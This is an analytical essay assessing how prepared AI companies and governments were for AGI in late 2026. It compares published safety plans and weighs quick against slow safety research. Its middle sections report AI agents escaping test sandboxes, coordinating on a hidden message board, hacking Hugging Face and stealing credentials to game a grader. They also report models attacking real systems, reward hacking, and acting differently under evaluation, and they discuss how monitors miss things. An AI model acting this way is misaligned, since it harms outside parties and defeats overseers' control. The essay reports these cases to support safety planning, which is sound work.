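The second line of defense is designed to work even if the first has failed. The company treats the model like an employee who may be working against it, and gives the model only the access its task requires. Automatic monitors that use little compute check everything the model does and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors, and then to people.

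Shah and colleagues' approach leaves out slow research bets, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, though they think these are also worth funding. It also excludes harms that arise from the interaction of many people and organisations, and the novel dangers of superintelligence. The most important omission is governance, which they consider at least as important as the technical work. Even if a company carried out the whole approach, the world could still be unready. For example, if one developer blocks dangerous uses and another doesn't, somebody with bad intentions will use the second one's model.

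### Six requirements

The plans share six requirements, though not every author stresses all of them. The standards in the middle column combine what the plans ask for.

| Requirement | What "acceptable" would mean | Where the plans disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Neither outsiders, insiders nor the model itself can take the weights, even if a capable state tries | Hobbhahn's minimum is RAND's level 4; Jurkovic wants protection against any state; Bowman puts the strictest standard off until the second stage |
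| Evidence that a model is aligned | A written argument, tested by people trying to break it, that the model can't cause severe harm or would be caught | Hobbhahn needs it for the first research system; Bowman wants the core problem solved before superhuman AI |
| Monitoring | Monitors cover the company's own internal use of AI, and staff know how often they miss things and can respond | Hobbhahn relies first on readable reasoning; Shah and colleagues rely on several tiers of AI monitors |
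| A plan for handing research to AI | The company has chosen the tasks, the share of computing power and the checks before each handover | Hobbhahn and Bowman build their plans around the handover; DeepMind treats it as one possible path |
| Authority to stop | Named people can halt training, know what evidence would make them do so, and have planned for the cost | Hobbhahn assumes at most three months' delay; Clymer includes a long joint pause; Albanie expects a stop whenever the company can't show that continuing is safe |
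| Government contacts | Officials know whom to call and have draft plans for an emergency | Hobbhahn expects few new laws; Jurkovic expected near-nationalisation; DeepMind leaves governance to others |

The disagreement matters most for security. One of Hobbhahn's readers pointed out that a company at security level 4 should expect to lose its weights if a leading state makes stealing them a top priority. AGI weights would obviously be a top priority, and Bowman himself expected them to be among the most sought-after assets in history. The reply to his checklist called for level 5 as soon as AI made AI research more than five times as fast, which would probably happen well before AI was broadly superhuman.

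Hobbhahn doubted that anybody could implement all of level 5 within two or three years. If both he and his critics are right, a company that waits until it needs that level will be years late. Working harder in the final months won't be enough, so the company should start on this requirement first. Securing the weights also doesn't protect the methods behind them. Bowman noted that an important research finding may take only a few sentences to explain, so a departing employee can leave with it in their head.

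The evidence requirement depends on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds. The easiest is that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, but they warned in 2025 that this argument might soon stop applying. The second is that the developers would notice harmful actions and correct them in time. The third is that the training process gives reason to expect good goals, which is hard to establish for situations the training never covered. The fourth would require understanding the model's workings well enough to certify it, and they thought researchers were a long way from that.

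Anthropic was similarly pessimistic on its alignment blog in 2025. It thought researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know that they had. If AGI arrived now, developers would have to rely mainly on the second kind of case, because it doesn't require anyone to know the model's goals. Its weakness is that the monitors are themselves AI systems, so the developer must also show that they wouldn't hide misbehavior by the model they are watching.

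That makes safety depend heavily on monitoring, and adding monitors helps only if they miss different things. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if they have the same blind spots, both will still miss one in ten. Hobbhahn wanted experiments to find out which case is closer to the truth for the monitors companies might use, and admitted that his plan combined safety measures without knowing how much their failures overlap.

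Bowman offers the most practical standard for authority to stop. His test, named after the AI scientist and well-known sceptic Yann LeCun, is whether a company's safety policy would still work if another developer copied it and put someone in charge who thought the safety concerns were nonsense. A good policy would make that developer behave safely, or at least fail visibly. Bowman thought this would be hard to achieve without trusted outside organisations to judge safety cases, and said a company should prepare financially to survive a pause. Hobbhahn doubted that companies could build a proper safety culture in time. He would settle first for leaders agreeing on what evidence would make them pause, and then actively looking for it.

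### Planning around governments

Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* assumes that governments won't react in time to do much beyond protecting the leading project. One reader called this assumption reasonable but objected to what it left out of the plan. If governments might still act, somebody should explain the risks to senior officials, practise answers to their doubts, and work out how a state would notice an emergency. Somebody should also draft proposals for a national or international AI project and for ways to verify that others keep to an agreement. These proposals would go unused until a crisis made officials want them.

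Hobbhahn welcomed the idea of a plan built around governments. That plan and his own complement each other, because a company can improve its monitoring without waiting for a law, and a legislature can prepare without knowing which safety method will work. His assumption that civil servants will not act is sensible for an engineer deciding what to build, but a poor one for civil servants themselves.

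Jurkovic assumed nearly the opposite. He expected the US government to put the AI companies under oversight close to nationalisation in late 2026, which hasn't happened. His practical point doesn't depend on the date. He thought officials would at some stage suddenly want to take control, and would do it badly if nobody had written a good plan or if safety experts lost their jobs in the process. He worried particularly about a takeover that came only after AGI, when it would cause confusion just as change was fastest.

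A technical plan for one company also doesn't cover the next company to reach the same capability. Another reader noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after o1 came out. If rivals follow AGI that quickly, the first company's good behaviour decides the outcome for about nine weeks. After that, the world needs defences against other developers' systems or an agreement limiting them, and both require governments.

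### Letting AI do the alignment work

All these plans expect AI to eventually do much of the safety research, which critics find circular. Zvi Mowshowitz compared Bowman's stages to the business plan of the underpants gnomes in *South Park*, who go from collecting underpants to making a profit with only a question mark in between. Anthropic has warned that if the models meant to do this work are inclined to sabotage it or hold back effort, the company must either distrust them and lose its best tools, or trust them and risk damage to the research that nobody notices.

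Hobbhahn's reply, in effect, is that the first system only needs to be safe enough, inside strong controls, to produce research that people can check. The argument works best for research whose results are easier to verify than to produce, such as finding a security flaw. It works less well for the question of whether a new training method gives a much smarter successor good goals, which is the question the handover is supposed to answer.

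People also disagree about what happens when each generation of AI helps to align the next. One critic of DeepMind's paper expected every model to be at best as well aligned as its predecessor, and probably slightly worse. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving good alignment, five in a row would have only a 77% chance. A defender of the approach saw no reason to assume steady decay, because a more capable model is also better at finding the situations in which its successor would misbehave. Nobody has evidence from systems at the relevant level, so for now this is a matter of judgment.

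DeepMind is better hedged here because its researchers develop safeguards that would be useful with or without automated safety research. But Albanie told Filan that using one aligned assistant to align its successor might well be too hard to justify, and that progress would then have to halt. In that case, the plan depends on the authority to stop when rivals are moving fastest and DeepMind would lose the most by stopping.

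### Plans without a budget

A reader who liked DeepMind's paper argued that it didn't address the main obstacle. The reader thought the safety team had good plans but lacked leaders willing to make even moderate sacrifices, and that the same was true of Anthropic. Hobbhahn had noticed a version of this problem in his own plan. A company that won't accept more than three months' delay may also refuse to double the cost of running its models to keep their reasoning readable.

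Publishing a plan still does some good. Albanie said one purpose of the DeepMind paper was to expose its choices to criticism, and that writing it forced the team to ask what evidence would make them abandon an assumption. Hobbhahn wanted companies to go further by telling their staff how much risk leaders were prepared to take and sharing detailed plans with outside experts, under confidentiality agreements if necessary.

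A planner running the readiness test should therefore grade a company on what it has paid for and rehearsed. For monitoring, that might mean a funded team with someone on duty at night. For the handover to AI, it means a share of computing power that the leadership has committed in advance, because the temptation to assign every automated researcher to the race for more capable AI will be strongest once those researchers exist.

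## How far is the world from that state at the end of 2026?

If AGI arrived this month, the world would not fully meet any of the six requirements. AI companies have improved most on monitoring, mainly because accidents in their own tests forced them to. They have shown much less progress on securing model weights, and no government has a tested way to stop a dangerous training run.

Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic because both published detailed accounts of what went wrong in 2026. A developer that published no such accounts would look better on this evidence without being any safer.

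### The Hugging Face incident

The closest thing to a live rehearsal happened in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, chiefly a research model it never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone and offline. Many got stuck, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages, used them to get online, and turned the service into a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

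The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's outside review found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents reaching the internet |
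| 4–8 July | Agents overload the service; security staff rebuild it, which wipes the board; agents restore the board and their internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and take credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's alert came 68 days after the first note and eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack by the time the two security teams spoke.

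Much of the delay was organisational, and a better alarm alone would not have fixed that. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, so their staff repaired the service and restarted the tests.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review left out the May warnings and the last days before detection. METR now wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

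### Monitoring since July

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but OpenAI hadn't switched them on for these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI improved its monitors on this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Still, the agents' reasoning was easy to read. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on. This supports Hobbhahn's decision to put readable reasoning first in his plan.

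OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For its stronger Astra models, the rule covers all use with tools. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI introduced all this within about five weeks of discovering the incident. It says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

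Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found problems immediately and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. Anthropic reported that the earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. The cause was different from OpenAI's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and connected it to the real internet. Claude then attacked real systems. Claude's goals didn't cause the misconfiguration, and Anthropic should have noticed it sooner.

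Anthropic has since built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A wider search of recent internal tests found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the test environment.

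A company also needs to know how much its monitors miss. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a good example of how to find out. After models it was testing cheated, AISI checked its monitor against cases that staff had identified by hand, and warned that its counts of cheating were still lower bounds. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, setting off a security alert.

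The main doubt is whether these measures will last. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May report for which AISI interviewed 25 experts, examines how oversight could worsen as AI advances. Monitors that rely on reading a model's reasoning are especially vulnerable, because they stop working if the model stops writing its reasoning down. Researchers also doubt that stronger security controls alone can prevent a repeat of July, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

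### Evidence that a model is aligned

The easiest kind of safety case, that a model is too weak to do severe harm, was already becoming less convincing before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

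In July, agents used such abilities to try to raise their score on a test. Many already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read the test's public documentation and expected the grader to also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this. The company also found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model, and that training had rewarded it.

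Some agents did better. A few read the message board, recognised what the others were doing and left. One rejected another's plan to use a hijacked system to email a dataset's real owner. But agents that had hesitated could still go ahead when another agent told them to. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task is impossible.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same test. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is a large practical improvement, and companies should use those protections internally, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's goals, because the same model behaved badly without the protections. A planner preparing for AGI needs to know what the model will do in a situation that nobody has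 set up safeguards for.

Tests may also mislead. Anthropic warned investors that Claude might change its behaviour when it detects or infers that it is being evaluated, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, which shows that an outside group can assess a safety case for current models, but nobody has an equivalent safety case for AGI.

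### Security of model weights

Hobbhahn's minimum was level 4 on RAND's scale. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends roughly that level for any developer whose AI can automate research. Anthropic's current protections are weaker. Since May 2025, its standard has not covered theft by sophisticated insiders or by employees working for a foreign state, which are among the most likely ways for weights to be stolen.

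Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that recommendation alone. For itself, it plans to fund and complete ambitious research projects on how to reach such security. It could finish them all and still be unable to protect its model weights. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, therefore overstated Anthropic's promise when she said that keeping its word would mean having that level of security.

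An incident in July gave some idea of the distance left. While looking for test answers, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and reached secret credentials for its cloud services. OpenAI reported no theft of model weights, but it quarantined those of the model responsible and has since tightened access to others. An attacker with a state's resources would be more patient than these agents were.

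### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's policy contains the clearest public definition of when early preparation becomes urgent. The company says it will have reached its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, which would make further acceleration likely.

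Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective computation grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Fitting two years of that progress into one multiplies effective computation by 9² = 81. A speed-up of *s* multiplies it by 9ˢ in a year, or about 76 for a speed-up of 1.97 and about 22 for 1.4.

In July, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold doesn't cover a case in which AI merely stops progress from slowing. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI, and AI keeps it steady, the company hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. But a company could then depend on AI for half its progress and remain below the threshold.

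In August, Anthropic said it hadn't reached the threshold, and METR's figure of 1.97 was just below it. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the definition (Rijo, 2026: *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Four days later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had, though she was writing in a personal capacity and hadn't seen the unredacted study. Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord thinks the test scores alone support a speed-up of only about 1.4, because one unusually large training run may explain much of the jump. She also reports that Anthropic said in its most recent filing that it has crossed the threshold and is still evaluating the implications.

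The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so it isn't evidence of whether the world has become more dangerous. Waiting for a firm measurement is also hard to defend because Anthropic's definition counts progress that the company *expects*, so a sensible planner would treat the threshold as crossed.

Besides security research, Anthropic says it will at that point keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from people or models, examine Claude's behaviour systematically, and find weaknesses in its safeguards better than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme do. The policy gives no deadline for these measures, and in most circumstances Anthropic doesn't promise to pause training until they are in place.

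The most definite consequence of passing the threshold is outside review. If a risk report covers such a model and omits information that a safety researcher would need, Anthropic must show a nearly unredacted version to at least one independent reviewer, who may publish criticism. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the next should appear by February 2027.

### Authority to stop

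Until February, Anthropic had a stronger pledge. It would stop training a sufficiently capable model unless it could be sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the older system as a set of capability levels, each with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the pledge, arguing that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace.

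The new policy still includes two promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with comparable models already meets that standard, it will delay until it does too. Neither promise covers a close race with careless rivals, the case that worries people most, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing then.

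OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in the 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It said it would first check that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change.

In practice, both companies have stopped work when something went wrong. After July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a main stage of training, on its newest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, at what it called significant cost, which makes the pause better evidence than a pledge. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

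But OpenAI stopped after an attack on another company, and decided on its own when to resume. Someone would have to stop an AGI project earlier, on evidence that leaders might dispute, while competitors kept going. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer usually decide this. The board and the company's oversight trust must also approve if the case for continuing relies heavily on what rivals are doing. By Bowman's test, a chief executive who thought the dangers were nonsense could approve almost anything, though published reports and outside reviewers would make that harder to hide.

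Financial incentives favor moving faster. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's central business plan as using AI to improve AI, with a warning that it will otherwise lose to rivals. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but expects any other limits on speed to apply to the whole industry.

### Handing research to AI

The handover has started, but no company has published a full plan for it. Claude writes more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic and helps design experiments, evaluate new models and perform safety audits, according to The Korea Times. Rodriguez reported that by August it was carrying out about a quarter of the company's research from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

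Anthropic's policy does not reserve a share of computing power for safety, one of the commitments Jurkovic wanted before the handover. It does require a risk report to cover any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis after concluding that a new internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones. By then the model may have done a month of research, which at twice the normal speed would be two months of progress.

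The policy does take one danger of the handover seriously. It warns that AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and says developers should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Somebody still has to work out how to check for this.

### What governments can do

No US federal law explicitly gives an official the power to halt a training run because the model might be dangerous, though such a power has been proposed. A president could try to use general emergency laws, but would probably face a court challenge while the run continued. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state stop their training runs.

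Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that rules for independent audits are taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress. Until those rules are in place, outsiders see what companies choose to show them. Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years to expand independent assessment with the consulting firm Accenture. This is progress, although a company that grants access can also withdraw it. The Korea Times carried a proposal to model mandatory audits of AI safety controls on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on companies' financial controls.

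The European Union has more power on paper. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so it is poorly suited to a model that a developer uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the one behind the July attack. A company that automated its own research might not sell its most dangerous model.

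No agreement lets the United States or China stop or inspect the other's training runs. If the US government halted an American project tomorrow, it would have no established way to verify that a Chinese project had stopped too.

### Verdicts and how long the gaps would take to close

| Requirement | Verdict | Main gap | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Not met | Protection against capable states and their insiders | Years |
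| Evidence that a model is aligned | Not met for AGI | A safety argument that doesn't depend on the model being too weak or on familiar tests | Years, and possibly a research breakthrough |
| Monitoring | Partly met | Complete coverage, known miss rates, and a substitute if reasoning stops being readable | Months for coverage; longer for the rest |
| A plan for handing research to AI | Not met | Committed computing power, and checks before each handover | Months to write and fund; longer to test |
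| Authority to stop | Partly met | A rule that still works in a close race | Months within a company; years between rivals |
| Government contacts and powers | Partly met | Power to halt an internal training run, and a plan for using it | Months for contacts and drafts; a year or more for laws; years for verification with China |

These times are rough judgments. The shorter ones assume that companies and officials treat the work as urgent, as OpenAI did in the weeks after July. The longer ones are harder to shorten with money, because a company has to rebuild systems and vet staff to defend against a state, and two governments that distrust each other have to agree on what inspectors may see.

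Under the shortest forecasts, planners have about a year. That is enough time to close the gaps in monitoring, write the handover plan and rehearse a halt, but probably not enough for every leading developer to reach level 4 security, let alone for a verified agreement with China. If AGI came within that year, people would have to rely heavily on catching a misaligned system as it misbehaved, at companies whose monitors have had only a few months of practice.

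## Which safety research gains from the heuristic, and which loses?

With a year to prepare, a developer can build better monitors and harder tests, but it can't prove that its model is safe or train a generation of new researchers. The readiness test therefore pushes people towards quick, rough work, and early weighting does the same less strongly. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much better the slow work would be and how likely AGI is to arrive before anyone finishes it.

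### Rough methods now, guarantees later

Formal verification is slower to develop than Google DeepMind's anytime approach, which accepts imperfections for the sake of speed, but it aims for stronger guarantees. In one ambitious version, researchers write a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI system will act on and specify precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A "gatekeeper" program then approves the system's plan only if it comes with a proof that it stays within those limits. If the model of the world is accurate, the proof holds however clever or hostile the system is. Engineers might be able to write such a model for an electricity grid, but nobody knows how to write one for a system doing open-ended research.

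ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, backs this approach through Safeguarded AI, a programme built around guarantees. When frontier AI advanced faster than the programme's founders had expected, they moved £18 million set aside for fine-tuning machine learning models into software tools, hoping to deliver more of them sooner. They also decided that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

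Its director, David Dalrymple, changed course more sharply. He had called himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", but according to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he announced his departure in April 2026 and now pursues an approach based on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. One person's change of mind is weak evidence about a method, but it does show another drawback of long programmes, which is that key people have to stay convinced until the end.

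### How long the work takes

The quickest work produces results within weeks or months. OpenAI extended its monitoring within about five weeks of discovering the July attack. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a harder project. In February 2026, the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The method had to match or beat the combined results of the hundreds of people in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of success because this was a research problem, and it set a deadline of January 2027. It finished in October, after seven and a half months.

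Other work can't go that fast however hard people try. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, and readers then need at least another year to take it in. Ord first heard about "AI governance" ten years ago from Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

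The times in this table combine such cases with rough judgment. The last column matters because an unfinished project isn't always worthless.

| Kind of work | Time before it pays off | What is left if AGI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Weeks to months | Most of it, because developers already use it |
| Applied alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend | Months, often in time for the next model | A better-behaved current model |
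| Interpretability for monitoring and investigations | 6–18 months | Tools that work on present models |
| Interpretability for full understanding | Many years | Partial explanations, some of them useful |
| Doctoral training | Four to six years | Skills and papers so far |
| Writing a book | About five years | Very little before publication |
| Founding a field | About ten years | A small group of people who know one another |
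| Alignment theory | Possibly decades, with human effort alone | A partial agenda that AI researchers might finish |

### A break-even rule

Suppose a researcher must choose between a quick project and a slow one. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives before the slow project pays off, and let *m* be the leverage of effort in those early scenarios relative to later ones. The quick project is worth one unit if AGI comes late and *m* units if it comes early, so its expected value is

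*pm* + (1 − *p*)

The slow project is worth nothing if AGI comes early and *V* units if it comes late, which gives it an expected value of (1 − *p*)*V*. Setting the two equal and solving for *V* gives

*V* = 1 + *mp* / (1 − *p*)

The slow project is better only if it is more than *V* times as valuable as the quick one in the scenarios where both are useful. With *p* = 0.2 and *m* = 3, for example, the quick project is worth 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The slow one keeps 80% of its value, so *V* is 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75.

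| Chance that AGI arrives first (*p*) | Value needed at equal leverage (*m* = 1) | Value needed if early effort counts three times as much (*m* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 10 |

The required value rises slowly at first and then very fast as early AGI becomes more likely. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, while Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance over the same period. With *m* = 3, a five-year project has to be 1.75 times as valuable as the quick alternative under Ord's estimate and four times as valuable under Greenblatt's. They could therefore agree on the project's merits and still disagree about whether a student should take it on.

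The rule also applies to formal guarantees. Suppose a rough method would remove a fifth of the risk, and a formal guarantee would remove nine-tenths of it but take five years. The guarantee would be 4.5 times as valuable, slightly above Greenblatt's threshold of four. If it had only a 50% chance of working, its expected value would be 2.25 times that of the rough method, which is below Greenblatt's threshold but still above Ord's.

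The rule is too harsh on slow projects in one respect, because it assumes that the quick project always finishes before AGI arrives. If there is a chance *q* that AGI arrives before even the quick project is finished, the term *mp* becomes *m*(*p* − *q*). With *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2 and *m* = 3, the threshold drops from 4 to 2.8. For someone who starts an 18-month project now and expects AGI in 2027, *q* is large.

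The value of *m* also depends on whether quick work does any good. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers the extreme case, in which AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and no available approach can make that less likely. A researcher who believes this should build up a research community and its infrastructure, even though the catastrophe will probably come first, because quick work would be useless. In the formula, *m* is then zero and *V* is one, whatever the timelines. The logic is sound, but few people can be confident of the premise. Anyone who thinks monitoring has even a small chance of catching a misaligned system in time has to set *m* above zero, and even a small *m* matters if *p* is high.

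### Ord's case for slow projects

Ord used to think he had no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He now thinks he gave that worry too much weight. A one in five chance that a book will come out too late lowers its expected value by 20%. He might regret writing it, but that loss is small compared with the differences in value between projects.

Ord's list of slow projects includes founding an organisation or a field, building a movement, foundational research, doctorates, large career changes, climbing the ranks of a government, and training promising students. Several of these grow by themselves. For example, Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord reckons the result is thousands of times what he could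 have achieved alone.

Ord concedes that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this is sometimes a stronger reason against a slow project than the risk that it finishes too late. With *m* = 3 and *p* = 0.2, that risk alone raises the threshold from 1 to 1.25, and leverage raises it by another 0.5. He still guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because people's best options are often several times as good as their second best.

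To check Ord's guess against the rule, suppose a person's best option has a 1/*r* chance of being at least *r* times as good as the next, so half of people have an option at least twice as good as any other. A slow best option would then survive a threshold of 1.25 in 80% of cases, 1.75 in 57%, and 4 in 25%. Ord's median date for AGI is twelve years away, so *p*, his chance of AGI arriving before a ten-year project produces results, is close to a half. If *p* is 0.45, the threshold is about 1.8 at equal leverage and 3.5 at *m* = 3, and the slow option survives in 55% or 29% of cases. "About half the time" is therefore reasonable on Ord's forecast, unless early effort has much more leverage. Someone who puts *p* at 75% would keep the slow option in at most a quarter of cases.

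The 80% figure for books is also somewhat high. If a book's influence is spread evenly over years five to fifteen, rather than all arriving in year five, Ord's forecast implies that the book keeps nearer 60% of its value. And *The Precipice* was unusually successful. Ord meets many people who say it drew them into working on the largest risks, which most authors can't expect.

Ord still describes the work as a race, which may be a sprint or a marathon, and he thinks people already working on AI safety underrate projects that need five years or more.

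### Does quick work keep its value if AGI comes late?

The break-even rule assumes that the quick project is worth just as much in later scenarios as a new project would be. Greenblatt said something similar in his reply to Ord. He expected work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones in most areas, and to do little harm there. He thought work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones.

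If the quick project keeps only a share *t* of its value when AGI comes late, the rule becomes

*V* = *t* + *mp* / (1 − *p*)

Halving *t* lowers the threshold by 0.5 in every case. At *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 3, it falls from 4 to 3.5, which will rarely change a decision. At *p* = 0.2 and equal leverage, it falls from 1.25 to 0.75, so a slow project can be the better choice even if it is somewhat less valuable than the quick one. Given his forecast, Greenblatt could still favour quick work if transfer were half what he claims. The claim about transfer matters much more to anyone with timelines like Ord's.

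The claim is most convincing for the people who do the work and least convincing for their particular results. Forethought notes that direct work on early scenarios builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer. A researcher who has spent two years investigating misbehaving models has learned things that will help with the next problem. But Forethought also lists projects that quick work doesn't replace. Helping a promising candidate win a state office is worth more if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidate may hold a more powerful post by then. An AI safety community in China will take a long time to build, and China's attitude is more likely to matter if AGI arrives later.

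Alignment tests become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, because more capable models are better at noticing faked data and suspicious obstacles. OpenAI found that some models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results remained useful for comparing models but were less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave. A company has to keep rebuilding such tests, and by 2035 the main value left from a 2026 test suite would be the experience of building it.

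Alignment training has a similar problem even within a single model. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it often generalises poorly, and Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change the model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training doesn't carry over reliably from one situation to another, researchers can't assume it will carry over to a system built differently.

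Transfer in the other direction, from long-term work to short timelines, is harder to judge because the best examples come from the past. Dafoe's effort to found a field looked like a long-term bet in 2016. Governments now want its practitioners, who will be useful whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040. Slow work can therefore help in what turns out to be a short timeline if it started ten years earlier, but this example doesn't show that a field founded this year would be useful in 2028.

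### If the next systems work differently

Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote. The year 2035 is nine years after, so he advises people who take longer timelines seriously to be less excited about approaches tailored to today's technology.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) addresses the same worry. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. DeepMind's team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably look roughly like current language models. Even if they don't, the team considers working hard to understand the most advanced models available a fairly robust strategy, since researchers can keep moving to new ones. The team says that anyone who expects wildly different systems should be less keen on nearly all empirical safety work, including DeepMind's, but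 would still struggle to say which basic science would last.

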